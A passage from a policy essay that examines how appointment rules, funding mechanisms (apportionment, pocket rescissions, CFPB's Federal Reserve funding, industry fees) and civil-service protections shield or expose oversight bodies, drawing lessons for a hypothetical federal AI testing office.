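A recent case about Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, suggests that this can work. In 2020 the head of its parent agency fired several network heads, and senators from both parties objected. Congress responded by requiring a majority vote of a separate seven-member board before anyone could remove a network head. In January 2025 Trump fired six of the seven. That July, while the board had no quorum, the agency told Voice of America's director, Michael Abramowitz, to take a management job in Greenville, North Carolina, or lose his post. He refused, and the agency said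 it was removing him.

On November 10, 2026, an appeals court upheld an order blocking the dismissal. Judge Pillard (2026) wrote in *Abramowitz v. Lake* that the rule requiring board approval is consistent with the president's constitutional powers and that the agency had ignored it. Trump had emptied the board, leaving no one who could approve the dismissal.

This protected Abramowitz's post much better than it protected his organization. The agency had already put him and about 1,300 colleagues on leave in 2025. A president could also fill the board with people willing to approve his dismissal, if the Senate confirmed them. The Supreme Court may also take a different view of the rule. Still, Abramowitz won an order keeping him in his post, and the dismissed inspectors general did not.

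### Holdovers, shared appointments and unfinished inquiries

Holdover rules, which let members stay on after their terms end, help when a president nominates nobody. The privacy board lost its quorum that way in Trump's first term, through ordinary departures, and The Intercept doubted in *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) that he was interested in naming new members at all. A right to stay until a successor arrives, with no one-year limit, would make such a gap less likely. It would not prevent dismissals like that of Felten, whom Trump fired just as his extra year was about to begin. It would also let a president keep a friendly member for years without asking the Senate to confirm anyone.

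Congress could give an AI review board stronger protection against refilling by letting party leaders in both houses choose some members and the president choose the others. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that people chosen by congressional leaders may investigate and report but may not enforce the law. This arrangement would therefore suit a board that studies AI accidents, but not one that licenses models. The president might still claim the power to fire the members chosen by congressional leaders. But those leaders would also choose the replacements, so firing members would delay the board's work without giving the president an ally.

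A statute could also limit how many seats a new government may fill in its first year, for instance to a third. This would partly address Kennedy's complaint about waiting until 2028, while keeping most of the experienced members if the president did not remove them. A president could still fire the rest and leave their seats empty, so the statute would also need to let the board keep working without a quorum.

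The cyber board needed such a rule for its Salt Typhoon inquiry. The privacy board had one, but its Section 702 report shows the risk that the only member left may be the one the president chose to keep. Congress could reduce that risk by assigning unfinished inquiries to career staff and holding them to the questions the full board had approved. The remaining members could add comments but not edit the text. Dismissed members could have the right to add a statement, after a security review, so that readers would at least see their views.

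## Funding: appropriations, fees and withheld money

An oversight body with a full board and a secure director still has to close if it cannot pay its staff. On October 1, 2025, the council that coordinates the US inspectors general sent its employees home because the White House budget office had declined to release its money. The council had about $27 million in its account, and Congress had not voted to cut its funding.

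### From Congress to the payroll

After the budget office apportions an appropriation, the department divides the money among its units. A unit then "obligates" its share by making a commitment that the government must pay for, such as a contract or a job offer. Finally, the Treasury pays the bills.

A hostile executive can try to cut off funding at any of these stages. A president can propose a budget of zero or veto a spending bill, but Congress sees both and can resist. Apportionment gets less attention, and an agency can do almost nothing to get around it. An official who spends more than the budget office has released faces discipline and possibly criminal penalties, according to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which three watchdog groups filed over the inspectors general's funding. A director who kept paying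 testers beyond the released amount would therefore risk prosecution.

The department can also redirect the money. Congress often gives a large agency a single sum and explains in a committee report how it wants the money divided, but these reports are not binding. The Indian Health Service had paid for a program for disabled children out of a lump sum, and in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts could not review the agency's decision to end it. An AI testing office inside a larger agency would face the same risk unless the appropriations act itself named the office and the amount.

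Congress also decides how long the money stays available. Agencies must obligate an annual appropriation by September 30, when the fiscal year ends. Multi-year money can be obligated for two years or more, and "no-year" money never expires. Some agencies charge fees to the companies they oversee, and a few have a source of funding that needs no yearly vote.

### The inspectors general's council

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) trains auditors, publishes inspectors general's reports and hears complaints about inspectors general. On paper, its funding was hard to interrupt. CIGIE planned a budget of $22.5 million for fiscal year 2026, and its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* requested only $1.85 million of that as a direct appropriation. Most of the rest came from the inspectors general's offices, which paid their shares a year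 in advance into a fund that never expired. The government shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, the first day of the fiscal year, should therefore not have affected the council.

On September 26 the budget office told the council that it had made a "policy decision" not to apportion any money for the year. A spokesperson for the office told MeriTalk that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan" and in some cases had lied to the public. The office cited two examples. One was a House investigation that accused the Pentagon's inspector general of misrepresenting when the National Guard deployed on January 6, 2021. The other was a 2019 Justice Department report that found no evidence of political bias in the opening of the Russia investigation.

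Even if both complaints were justified, closing this body was an odd response, because its Integrity Committee investigates misconduct by inspectors general. The law also gives the budget office few grounds for holding money in reserve. The watchdog groups' complaint lists three: preparing for contingencies, saving money through greater efficiency, and following a specific instruction in another law. Congress deleted a fourth ground, "other developments", in 1974 to stop presidents from using it to withhold money over policy disagreements.

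The council had to furlough 25 permanent employees, according to FEDmanager's *White House Moves to Defund Key Oversight Office; Websites Go Dark*. It hosted the websites of 28 inspector general offices. At least 15 sites with whistleblower hotlines went dark, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). Many offices set up temporary sites, and Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee posted the hotlines on their own page.

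Republicans objected as well. Collins and Grassley (2025), who chaired the Senate's Appropriations and Judiciary committees, wrote to the budget director, Russell Vought, on September 29 to ask what legal authority he was relying on and why he could not review the council's work while it stayed open. James Walkinshaw (2025), a House Democrat, asked who would perform the duties that the law assigns to the council. The budget office soon released $5 million for a committee within the council that tracks pandemic spending, but the rest of the council waited until November 18 for its money.

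Even then, the release document from the Office of Management and Budget (2025) gave the council only $4.3 million of its $27.6 million and deferred the other $23.3 million until fiscal year 2027. It also limited the first instalment to salaries, expenses and legally required payments through January 30, 2026. OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund*, a page on a site that tracks these documents, shows another $3.1 million for the second quarter, which brought the total to a quarter of the available balance. In earlier years the council had usually received at least $18 million at the start of the year. Congress still supported the council, since a later entry on OpenOMB lists a new appropriation of $5.45 million.

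The senators' pressure probably helped to reopen the council, but a new spending law may be another cause. Six days before the release, the law had banned federal layoffs until January 30, the same date as in the release document. The watchdog groups suggest the budget office may have thought this law required it to keep the council's staff. In December the groups sued to free the remaining money, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Office of Management and Budget* (2025) lists the case as ongoing.

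Congress may still abolish the council. In September 2026 the House Oversight Committee advanced a bill that would do so and give the White House authority over inspectors general, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). Newhouse (2026), in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, reported that the bill's supporters cite a finding by Congress's auditors that the council often missed requirements when it investigated misconduct. The council's critics could have made that case to Congress in 2025 without first cutting off its money.

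The no-year fund kept the council's money from expiring, but it also made the withholding easier to prolong. An annual appropriation expires on September 30, which forces a decision by then, whereas the budget office could postpone releasing a no-year balance by entering it on a line marked "Apportioned in FY 2027".

Outsiders can see that line only because a 2022 law requires the budget office to publish its apportionments. Congress passed the law after Trump's first impeachment, which concerned withheld aid to Ukraine, The Washington Times reported. The office took the database down in March 2025. In July a judge ordered it restored, and in August the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2025) ended a temporary pause on that ruling. According to *Court once again shuts down OMB attempts to keep spending secret*, by CREW, one of the groups that sued, the office then posted thousands of documents, but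 some referred to binding "spend plans" that it kept secret until the judge ordered their release too.

### Impoundment and the pocket rescission

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 after Richard Nixon refused to spend money it had appropriated. Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel funds must ask Congress, and may withhold them for up to 45 days while it considers the request. If Congress does not approve the cut in that time, the president must release the money. The Act also allows a president to delay spending within a fiscal year, but not because of a policy disagreement.

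A "pocket rescission" is a request to cancel funding that reaches Congress fewer than 45 days before the money expires. The president withholds the money while the request is pending, and it expires before the 45 days are over. Trump used this method in August 2025 to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid (Executive Watch, 2026, *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*).

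The White House argues that the 1974 Act allows this because the Act does not expressly forbid it. The Government Accountability Office says the Act requires the money to be released unless Congress completes a bill to cancel it. A trial judge agreed that the administration's position had "no support in the text" of the Act, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*.

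The Supreme Court nevertheless let the money lapse in September 2025. In a brief order, the Court said the government had "made a sufficient showing" that the Act did not allow aid groups to sue. It added that harm to the conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the groups' losses. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) notes that the Court expressly left the merits undecided. No court has yet upheld a pocket rescission on its merits.

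On September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, Trump announced a second one, covering $810 million for health, education and other programs. The House had already recessed until after the elections. The Government Accountability Office repeated that the practice was illegal, and Vought replied that the office was "hyper partisan". Some Republicans, including Collins, joined Democrats in condemning the move. A lawsuit is under way, but the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities does not expect a quick decision.

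An AI testing office would have one advantage over the aid groups, because withholding its money would have much less to do with foreign affairs, but finding a plaintiff would be harder. The office itself could hardly sue the president, it would probably have few grant recipients, and the companies it tests might welcome its closure. The 1974 Act lets the head of the Government Accountability Office sue to free withheld money, but this has happened only once, in 1975. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) observes that appropriations law is often exempt from judicial review.

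### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 and tried to keep its funding out of yearly budget fights. The director decides how much the Bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings", up to a cap. The original cap was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, or about $598 million, and it rose with inflation to about $823 million for 2025. The statute also exempts the money from apportionment, so the budget office cannot withhold it as it did the council's.

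Payday lenders argued that this arrangement violated the Constitution's rule that money may leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. The Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and authorize spending for stated purposes. He pointed out that early Congresses had let customs officers and the Post Office fund themselves from the money they collected. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the Bureau could operate indefinitely without having to ask Congress for money.

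Congress still had some control. In July 2025 it cut the cap from 12% to 6.5%, which lowered that year's ceiling from about $823 million to $446 million. The cut was part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in each house.

The executive found another way to cut off the money. In February 2025 Vought, who was also the Bureau's acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the Bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it already had $711.6 million. Mick Mulvaney, an acting director in Trump's first term, had also requested nothing in 2018, when the Bureau had $177 million in reserve. A single request for nothing can be ordinary thrift when an agency has savings, but the theory the administration adopted in November 2025 would have stopped the transfers for as long as the Federal Reserve was losing money.

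The Justice Department concluded that "combined earnings" meant profits. The Federal Reserve had been running at a loss since 2022 because it was paying banks more interest than it earned on its bonds. On this reading, the Fed had no earnings to transfer to the Bureau, which would run out of money in early 2026.

The argument has some basis in ordinary language, since people often say that a company with losses has no earnings. But the Federal Reserve had kept making the transfers through more than two years of losses. The law governing the Federal Reserve uses "net earnings" elsewhere for what remains after expenses, which suggests that "earnings" alone means income. Congress also set the new 6.5% cap while the Federal Reserve was losing money, and halving a transfer that was already zero would have had little point.

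A judge in Washington rejected the theory in December 2025, and the next month Vought asked for $145 million. On September 25, 2026, a federal judge in Oregon ruled for a coalition of states that had also sued. The court held that the Bureau's head must request the funding it needs, and that the refusal to do so was unlawful and violated the separation of powers (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026). In *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, Berry (2026) counted two similar decisions by other judges.

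The administration has suspended the policy, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*, but can still appeal. Vought has since left the Bureau, and Mark Paoletta is now acting director. Before leaving, Vought told a House panel that the Bureau should not "exist in its current form" and urged Congress to rein in its funding further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*. The Bureau kept much of its staff only because a court blocked mass layoffs.

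The Bureau's designers bypassed both the yearly vote in Congress and the budget office, but they still relied on the director to ask for the money. The president can dismiss that director at will and choose one who won't ask. Court orders only partly solve this, because a judge can require a request but the statute leaves the amount largely to the director. A director who wants a weak Bureau can ask for just enough to keep it running. A safer law would require a fixed sum to be transferred on a fixed date, without any request.

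### Fees from industry

Fees reduce an oversight body's dependence on taxpayers, but not necessarily on Congress or the president. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products, but the agency can spend those fees only to the extent that an annual appropriations act allows. In 2013, automatic budget cuts kept the FDA from spending about $85 million in fees that companies had already paid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly its whole budget from the companies it licenses but still needs an appropriation every year. By contrast, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges them directly and spends the money without an annual appropriation.

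The main objection to fees is that they give industry influence. Every five years the FDA negotiates with drug companies over fees and review deadlines before Congress renews the fee program. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. The deadlines may have mattered more than the source of the money, but companies had obtained those deadlines in exchange for fees.

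The Office of Thrift Supervision is a worse precedent. It depended on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could change regulators by changing its charter. Washington Mutual paid between 12% and 15% of the office's income before the bank collapsed in 2008. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. Its lenient supervision had several causes, but the office had a reason to please large banks that could take their fees elsewhere.

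An AI testing office would have even fewer customers. Suppose five developers voluntarily pay $4 million a year each to fund a $20 million office with 50 staff. If one left after a harsh report, the office would lose a fifth of its income, enough to pay for ten employees and their share of the computing, and the other four developers would see the effect of leaving.

A compulsory fee set by a statutory formula would remove most of this pressure, since a developer would owe the same amount after a bad report as after a good one. The Treasury should collect the fee, because if the office demanded money from companies, government lawyers could more easily argue after *Slaughter* that it wields executive power against private parties. That would weaken any protection its director had against dismissal. Developers could also try to influence public funding by lobbying the legislators who vote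 on it, but a voluntary fee still seems the worst of these choices in so small an industry.

### A $20 million office loses six months

Suppose an office has an annual budget of $20 million, with $12 million for its 50 staff and $8 million for computing and contracts. The budget office releases nothing from October 1 until April 1, and 15 employees find other jobs in the meantime. From April to September, the remaining 35 cost $4.2 million. The office still commits the full $8 million for computing and contracts, so it uses $12.2 million of its budget. The table shows what happens to the remaining $7.8 million, and how fees that bypass the budget office would change the outcome.

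| Source of money | October to March | By September 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The office closes | $7.8 million expires |
| Two-year appropriation, in its first year | The office closes | $7.8 million stays usable for another year |
| Fees that the budget office must release | The office closes while companies pay in $10 million | $7.8 million stays in the fund |
| Fees exempt from apportionment, with a director who collects them | The office works normally | It has spent the $20 million as planned |
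| The same exempt fees, with a director who stops collecting them | A $5 million reserve covers salaries until the end of February | The office has been closed since March |

Two-year money would let the office keep the $7.8 million but not the 15 people, and it may still lose the money. Legislators who see a large unspent balance may conclude that the office needs less next year. The president could also try a pocket rescission in the second September, when the two-year money is about to expire. If the annual appropriation stayed frozen past April, he could do the same in the first September and cancel all $20 million.

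The office can work normally only if it is exempt from apportionment and its director is willing to collect the fees. Congress could make the office less dependent on its director by requiring the Treasury to bill companies automatically. A hostile director could still leave the money unspent, but would then have to explain why a fully funded office was doing no testing.

### Legislative control of protected money

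An agency funded by annual appropriations must explain itself to elected representatives every year. If a testing office had a permanent fund, Congress would have to pass a new law to restrain it. Congress did halve the cap on the Bureau's funding, but it did not have to overcome a veto because the president favored the cut.

This objection became stronger in 2026. When commissions were independent, standing funding protected them from both Congress and the president. After *Slaughter*, the president controls most agencies that regulate companies, and standing funding mainly protects that control from Congress. A president who used an AI regulator to harass a disfavored developer could continue without asking Congress for more money. Annual appropriations are therefore probably better for a regulator that can block models, despite the risk of withholding. Standing funding is easier to justify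 for an office that only tests models and publishes the results.

Even that office does not need permanent funding. Congress could appropriate its money for five years at a time, so that the funding would outlast a single presidential term but still need renewal. The act could release one-twelfth of each year's money every month without a decision by the budget office. This has a modest precedent. According to the council's own release document, its money under the stopgap spending law was "automatically apportioned". The budget office had made that rule and could change it, but it would have to follow a statute.

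The act could also keep withheld money available for as many extra days as the executive had withheld it, which would remove the benefit of a pocket rescission. Under these rules, the $20 million office would have about $1.7 million to spend on October 1. A hostile executive could still order it not to spend the money, but unless someone gave that order, its finance staff could lawfully pay the testers. Under the present system, they may pay nobody until the budget office acts.

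## Duties written into law, and the staff to perform them

A director who has the money to test AI models can still choose not to test any. An executive order can require testing, but only until a later president cancels it. A duty in a statute lasts until Congress repeals it, and a court may order the director to perform it. How much this helps depends on how Congress worded the duty and whether the office still has the staff to carry it out. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has been the main test of both since February 2025, when its acting director told the staff to stop work.

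### What a court can enforce

In a statute, "may" normally gives an official a power and "shall" imposes a duty, but not every "shall" is enforceable. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued to make the government protect wild land in Utah from off-road vehicles. Under the law, the government "shall" manage the land so as not to spoil it as wilderness. The Supreme Court ruled against the groups because the law set a goal and left the means to the agency. It held that people can sue over an agency's inaction only when the agency has failed to take a discrete action that the law requires.

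Courts are also reluctant to tell an agency whom to investigate. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should not normally review an agency's refusal to enforce a law.

The table applies these rules to four ways of writing a law for a testing office.

| Wording | What a hostile director could do | Would a court step in? |
|---|---|---|
| The office may test advanced models | Test none | Almost certainly not |
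| The office shall promote the safe development of AI | Hold a conference | Probably not, because the law names no particular act |
| The office shall maintain a unit that tests advanced models | Keep a unit of two people | Probably if the director closed the unit, less likely if it was only too small |
| The office shall test each model a developer submits and publish the results within 60 days | Run a superficial test | Probably if the report was missing, but not if it was merely poor |

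The last version is the strongest because a missed date is easy to prove, but no wording can make a court judge the quality of a test.

Someone must also have standing to sue, which requires a concrete injury that a court could remedy. General worry about AI would not be enough. Congress can help by giving the public a right to a particular document. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information they said the law required a lobbying group to disclose. Under a similar provision, a hospital choosing an AI system could sue for an overdue test report. The hospital would have a better case than an advocacy group that just wanted the office to do more, since the Court has become stricter about what counts as an injury.

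### The attempt to close the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The 2010 law that created the Bureau gives it many specific duties, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) lists. The Bureau must maintain a complaints unit with a single toll-free number, a website and a database. It must have offices for fair lending, financial education, service members and older Americans. Its director must testify before Congress twice a year. The law also lets the Bureau write rules, sue companies and examine lenders, but leaves it much more choice about how to use those powers.

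Russell Vought became the Bureau's acting director on February 7, 2025, and three days later ordered employees to stop all work. The Bureau fired its probationary and fixed-term employees, then prepared to lay off almost everyone else, about 1,175 people. It obtained permission to give them only 30 days' notice by citing Vought's stop-work order as an extraordinary circumstance.

The National Treasury Employees Union, several consumer groups and others sued. On the afternoon of February 14, while the lawyers were at a hearing, Bureau officials were still sending the government's personnel office the list of people to be fired. By five o'clock the two sides had agreed on a temporary halt.

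On March 28, Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things in place until the court decides the case. She found that the administration was probably trying to close an agency that only Congress could close. She accepted that presidents may change the Bureau's priorities, and said she would have given that interest heavy weight if the dispute had been about how vigorously to enforce the law or which lenders to watch.

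The consumer groups had standing because they used what the Bureau produced. The Virginia Poverty Law Center relied on the Bureau's complaints system to help clients, and the National Consumer Law Center drew on its data for legal reference works. An AI testing office would similarly gain potential plaintiffs by publishing regularly, and would have very few if it had never published anything.

Much of the evidence concerned whether the Bureau could perform its legal duties without staff. On March 2, the day before a hearing, the Bureau's chief legal officer told employees to do any work the law required without asking for permission first. The head of research replied that the division had lost people, contractors and data. The chief operating officer, Adam Martinez, said that the complaints hotline was open but could not say who answered it. An employee stated in writing that a senior executive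 expected the Bureau to become a room with "five men and a phone in it". Even a Bureau that small would still have had a toll-free number. Martinez said the executive's reported expectation was inconsistent with the leadership's instructions, and the judge did not need to settle the point.

### How many people does a duty need?

On April 11, 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington narrowed the injunction. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the court let the Bureau lay off employees only after a "particularized assessment" found that it could perform its statutory duties without them. The Bureau promptly issued layoff notices to about 90% of its staff.

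Jackson doubted that anyone had made a real assessment in so few days. She blocked the layoffs and wrote that officials were "thumbing their nose at both this Court and the Court of Appeals", as KUOW's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules* reported. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the appeals judges voted two to one on April 28 to withdraw the permission. This left the Bureau unable to lay off anyone.

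In August a different majority sided with the administration. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit, held that employees who lose their jobs must use the appeals system Congress created for civil servants. The court also rejected the consumer groups' claims because they had combined firings, canceled contracts and closed offices into one alleged decision to shut the Bureau, which was not a final action the court could review. Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented and, like Jackson, wrote that a president could not abolish the Bureau alone, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Court Vacates Preliminary Injunction in NTEU v. CFPB* (2025).

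Katsas had a point about the role of judges, since the 2010 law does not say how many people the Bureau needs, and a court that protects the whole workforce ends up supervising personnel decisions it knows little about. But if challengers have to contest each canceled contract and closed office separately, the agency may be gone before they finish. The special appeals system was also impaired that August. Its final stage inside the government, the Merit Systems Protection Board, had no quorum from when Trump fired members until the Senate confirmed a new member in October, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump Picks to Key Labor Department, EEOC Posts* (2025) noted.

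On December 17, the full appeals court set aside the August ruling and restored the block on firings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB* (2025).

The administration then proposed a more careful plan. In a March 31, 2026 motion, the CFPB (2026) told the court that this plan replaced all earlier ones and that its leaders would not close the agency. Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026) reported that the Bureau would keep about 556 employees, including some in supervision, enforcement, research and complaints. This was just under half of the 1,174 who remained and about a third of the 1,723 it once had. On June 19, the full court refused to let the plan proceed immediately and asked Jackson to decide whether the plan justified changing the injunction.

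She has not had to decide yet, because in July both sides asked her to wait for the Senate to vote on Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for director, who could review the plan if confirmed. She agreed, and the injunction stayed in force. At his confirmation hearing, Johnson declined to endorse abolishing the Bureau, calling it "a creature of statute", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Director Nominee Brian Johnson Won't Endorse Eliminating the CFPB* (2026). A Senate committee advanced his nomination by 13 votes to 11 on September 17. If the Senate has not confirmed a director by January 3, 2027, the two sides must tell Jackson the next day whether the pause should continue.

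So the statute has kept the Bureau in existence, but not at full strength. The Bureau lost about a third of its workforce before the new plan reached the court, although judges had blocked mass layoffs for most of that time. In 2026 its leaders closed regional offices and told employees to work in Washington, which would require some to move. Many staff believed the aim was to get around a court's hold on layoffs by making people resign, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB's Return-to-Office Plan Sets Stage for Resignation Wave*. The pause requested in the CFPB and NTEU's *Joint Status Report and Motion for Partial Stay* (2026) does not cover the instruction to work in Washington.

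These departures also weakened one of the Bureau's arguments for layoffs. Vought had warned that the Bureau would run out of money in late 2026 if it stayed the same size. By July, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU Jointly Seek and Obtain Stay of Litigation* (2026), its chief financial officer was telling the court that it could afford its remaining staff indefinitely, partly because so many people had left.

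### The claimed legal minimum

The Education Department offered a similar defense and did better in court. In March 2025 it announced it would cut about half its staff but still deliver every program the law required. States, school districts and unions sued. A federal judge in Boston ordered the department to take the employees back because he thought it could not perform its statutory duties without them. In July, in *McMahon v. New York*, the Supreme Court suspended his order without explanation, and the layoffs went ahead while the lawsuit continued. The Court had let layoffs across the government proceed earlier that month (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Confirms Trump's Personnel Chief as Federal Layoffs Loom*, 2025).

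Because the Court gave no reasons, it is hard to say why the department's employees lost their jobs and the Bureau's mostly did not. Jackson had internal emails and two days of testimony showing a plan to close the agency completely. A more patient executive would leave less evidence and start with something like the plan for 556 people.

Congress could make the legal minimum harder to understate by writing the workload into the law, because a judge could then follow the staffing calculation without knowing anything about AI. If an AI testing office has 60 employees and a duty to publish one report a year, a hostile director could plausibly claim that six people are enough. But if the law requires a separate report on each submitted model, developers submit 24 models a year, and each model occupies four testers for six weeks, the office has 576 weeks of work a year. At about 44 working weeks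 per tester, it needs about 13 testers, plus managers and people to maintain the computers.

The figures would go out of date, because automated testing might cut the work to a tenth or new models might need far more of it. The statute should therefore require the office to publish a workload estimate every year. Detailed duties can also constrain a good director. If Congress named a particular test, staff would have to keep running it even after every model had passed it. It is safer to require a report on each model's cyber and biological risks and leave the methods to the testers.

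Another option is to set a minimum number of employees in law. For several years, Congress required the Border Patrol to maintain at least 21,370 agents. The agency fell well short because it could not recruit and keep enough people, even under political leaders who wanted more agents. An AI office would be hiring in a much more competitive market.

### Ordinary job protection

Most permanent federal employees have more protection from dismissal than the officials who lead their agencies. Once they complete a trial period, their agency can dismiss them only for poor performance, misconduct or another reason that would "promote the efficiency of the service". It must normally give them 30 days' written notice and a chance to reply, and they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. A hostile executive who wants to fire a particular tester therefore has to produce evidence against that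 person.

A reduction in force, the formal term for a federal layoff, avoids this because the agency abolishes the job without accusing the employee of anything. Managers must rank employees in the affected unit by type of appointment, military service, length of service and performance, and higher-ranked employees may be able to take the jobs of lower-ranked ones. These rules make it hard to single out individuals, but the ranking protects nobody if the agency abolishes the whole unit. Bureau staff heard in February 2025 that there would be "no positions to compete for".

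New employees are easier still to dismiss. Their trial period usually lasts one year, or two for many hired outside the standard competitive process, and they have very limited rights of appeal until it ends. In February 2025 the government's personnel office asked agencies for lists of recent hires because they were the easiest to fire, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Lays Off Dozens of Employees as Headquarters Remains Closed*. NPR's *Dozens of CFPB workers are fired as the agency remains shuttered* reported that the Bureau's union identified about 73 members who lost their jobs in one night.

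NIST faced the same pressure. Early reports suggested that it might dismiss about 500 probationary employees, which alarmed supporters of the US AI center because most of the center's staff were new. NIST ultimately dismissed dozens of people in early March. In September a federal judge in California ruled that the personnel office had unlawfully directed the mass firings across the government. He did not order agencies to take people back, because too much had changed and many had found other jobs.

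There is a reasonable case for a trial period, since managers can't always tell from an interview whether someone is good at the work. But in a new AI office, almost everyone is on trial at once. If the office opens the year before an election and hires people with a two-year trial period, the next president can dismiss nearly all of them without giving much of a reason.

### Schedule Policy/Career

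The Trump administration has also created a way to remove protection from permanent employees. On his first day back in office, Trump revived Schedule F, a plan from the end of his first term, and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career. It covers career jobs that influence policy. The personnel office estimated that about 50,000 positions, roughly 2% of the workforce, would qualify, and it completed the rule in February 2026. Once the president moves a job into the schedule, the person in it can no longer appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

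The administration argues that elected leaders cannot carry out their program if managers cannot remove career officials who obstruct it. The rule still requires merit-based hiring and forbids dismissals based on political loyalty. But an employee who thinks a dismissal was political can no longer complain to the usual independent body, so these protections depend largely on whether the agency polices itself.

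An engineer who only runs tests has a good argument that the job doesn't involve policy, but that argument is weaker for someone who decides which models to test or drafts the guidance that developers follow. A hostile executive wouldn't need to reclassify the whole office as policy staff, because the few people in those roles decide what the others work on.

Biden's personnel office had tried to prevent this with a rule in April 2024, but the same office under Trump replaced it less than two years later. If Congress wants an AI office's senior testers to keep their appeal rights, it should write those rights into the statute.

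### The ruling on immigration judges

Even a statute may not protect the most senior staff from being fired. Immigration judges are Justice Department lawyers who decide whether people can stay in the country. The department fired two of them, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, who appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. On March 20, 2026, the Board agreed with the administration that the attorney general can fire immigration judges and other "inferior officers" without restriction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). In June, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the Board's decisions, agreed to have all its judges hear the case.

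The Board's position is far broader than the case required. It would treat the statutory protections of every inferior officer as unconstitutional. A few months later, the district judge who ruled for Mary Comans, the disaster agency's chief financial officer, reached the opposite view. The Board is also no longer very independent. The president can dismiss its members at will, and in August it had two Republicans and an empty third seat, according to FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*.

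The effect on an AI office would depend on which of its staff count as officers. The Supreme Court reserves the term for people who hold a continuing position and exercise "significant authority", such as judges who decide cases. A tester who measures a model and writes a report is probably an ordinary employee. If the law let that tester order a developer to delay a release, the tester would look much more like an officer and might lose all job protection. Ordinary employees' job protection may not be entirely secure either. The Congressional Research Service notes that civil-service tenure rests largely on the same nineteenth-century opinions that support protection for inferior officers, and that *Slaughter* may have implications for both.

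### Hiring experts without making them easy to fire

Standard federal hiring takes months, and ordinary salaries top out just below $200,000, far less than the leading AI companies pay. Agencies have several ways around these limits. They can hire specialists outside the competitive process, often for a fixed term of two to four years. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, they can borrow people from universities and nonprofits for up to two years at a time, while the home institution continues to employ them. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, can hire scientists at higher pay for terms of about four years.

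These arrangements suit many engineers, who want to spend a few years in public service and then return to research or industry. They also suit a field where specialist knowledge can quickly become outdated. But fixed-term staff are among the first to lose their jobs in a layoff, and an executive can let their terms run out. A professor on loan from a university can be sent back within weeks. The Bureau's leaders fired their fixed-term staff at the same time as their probationary staff, before they had prepared the larger layoffs.

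Suppose 45 of an office's 60 employees have two-year terms that end at different times. If a president renews none of them, the office will lose about 22 people in the first year and the rest in the second. Because their terms would have expired, they would have no dismissal or layoff to challenge. If the other 15 employees are mostly administrators, the office could no longer test AI models.

Congress could avoid the worst of this by requiring enough permanent technical staff to run the tests that the law demands, which would be 13 testers in the earlier example. It could also let the office offer permanent staff the higher pay rates that agencies now tend to reserve for temporary posts, and shorten the trial period for people who have already worked there on a fixed term. The other specialists could still be temporary. Permanent experts would be harder to replace if their skills went out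 of date, and a few would probably stay too long, but an office of 60 could manage that with only 13 such posts.

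## Oversight outside the federal executive: Congress, states and private auditors

A president can weaken a federal AI office in many ways because the office belongs to the executive branch. Congress could avoid most of them by employing the testers itself, leaving the testing to the states or relying on government-licensed private firms. Under any of these arrangements, the president could not simply dismiss the people in charge, but someone else could still shut the testing down.

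### The Government Accountability Office

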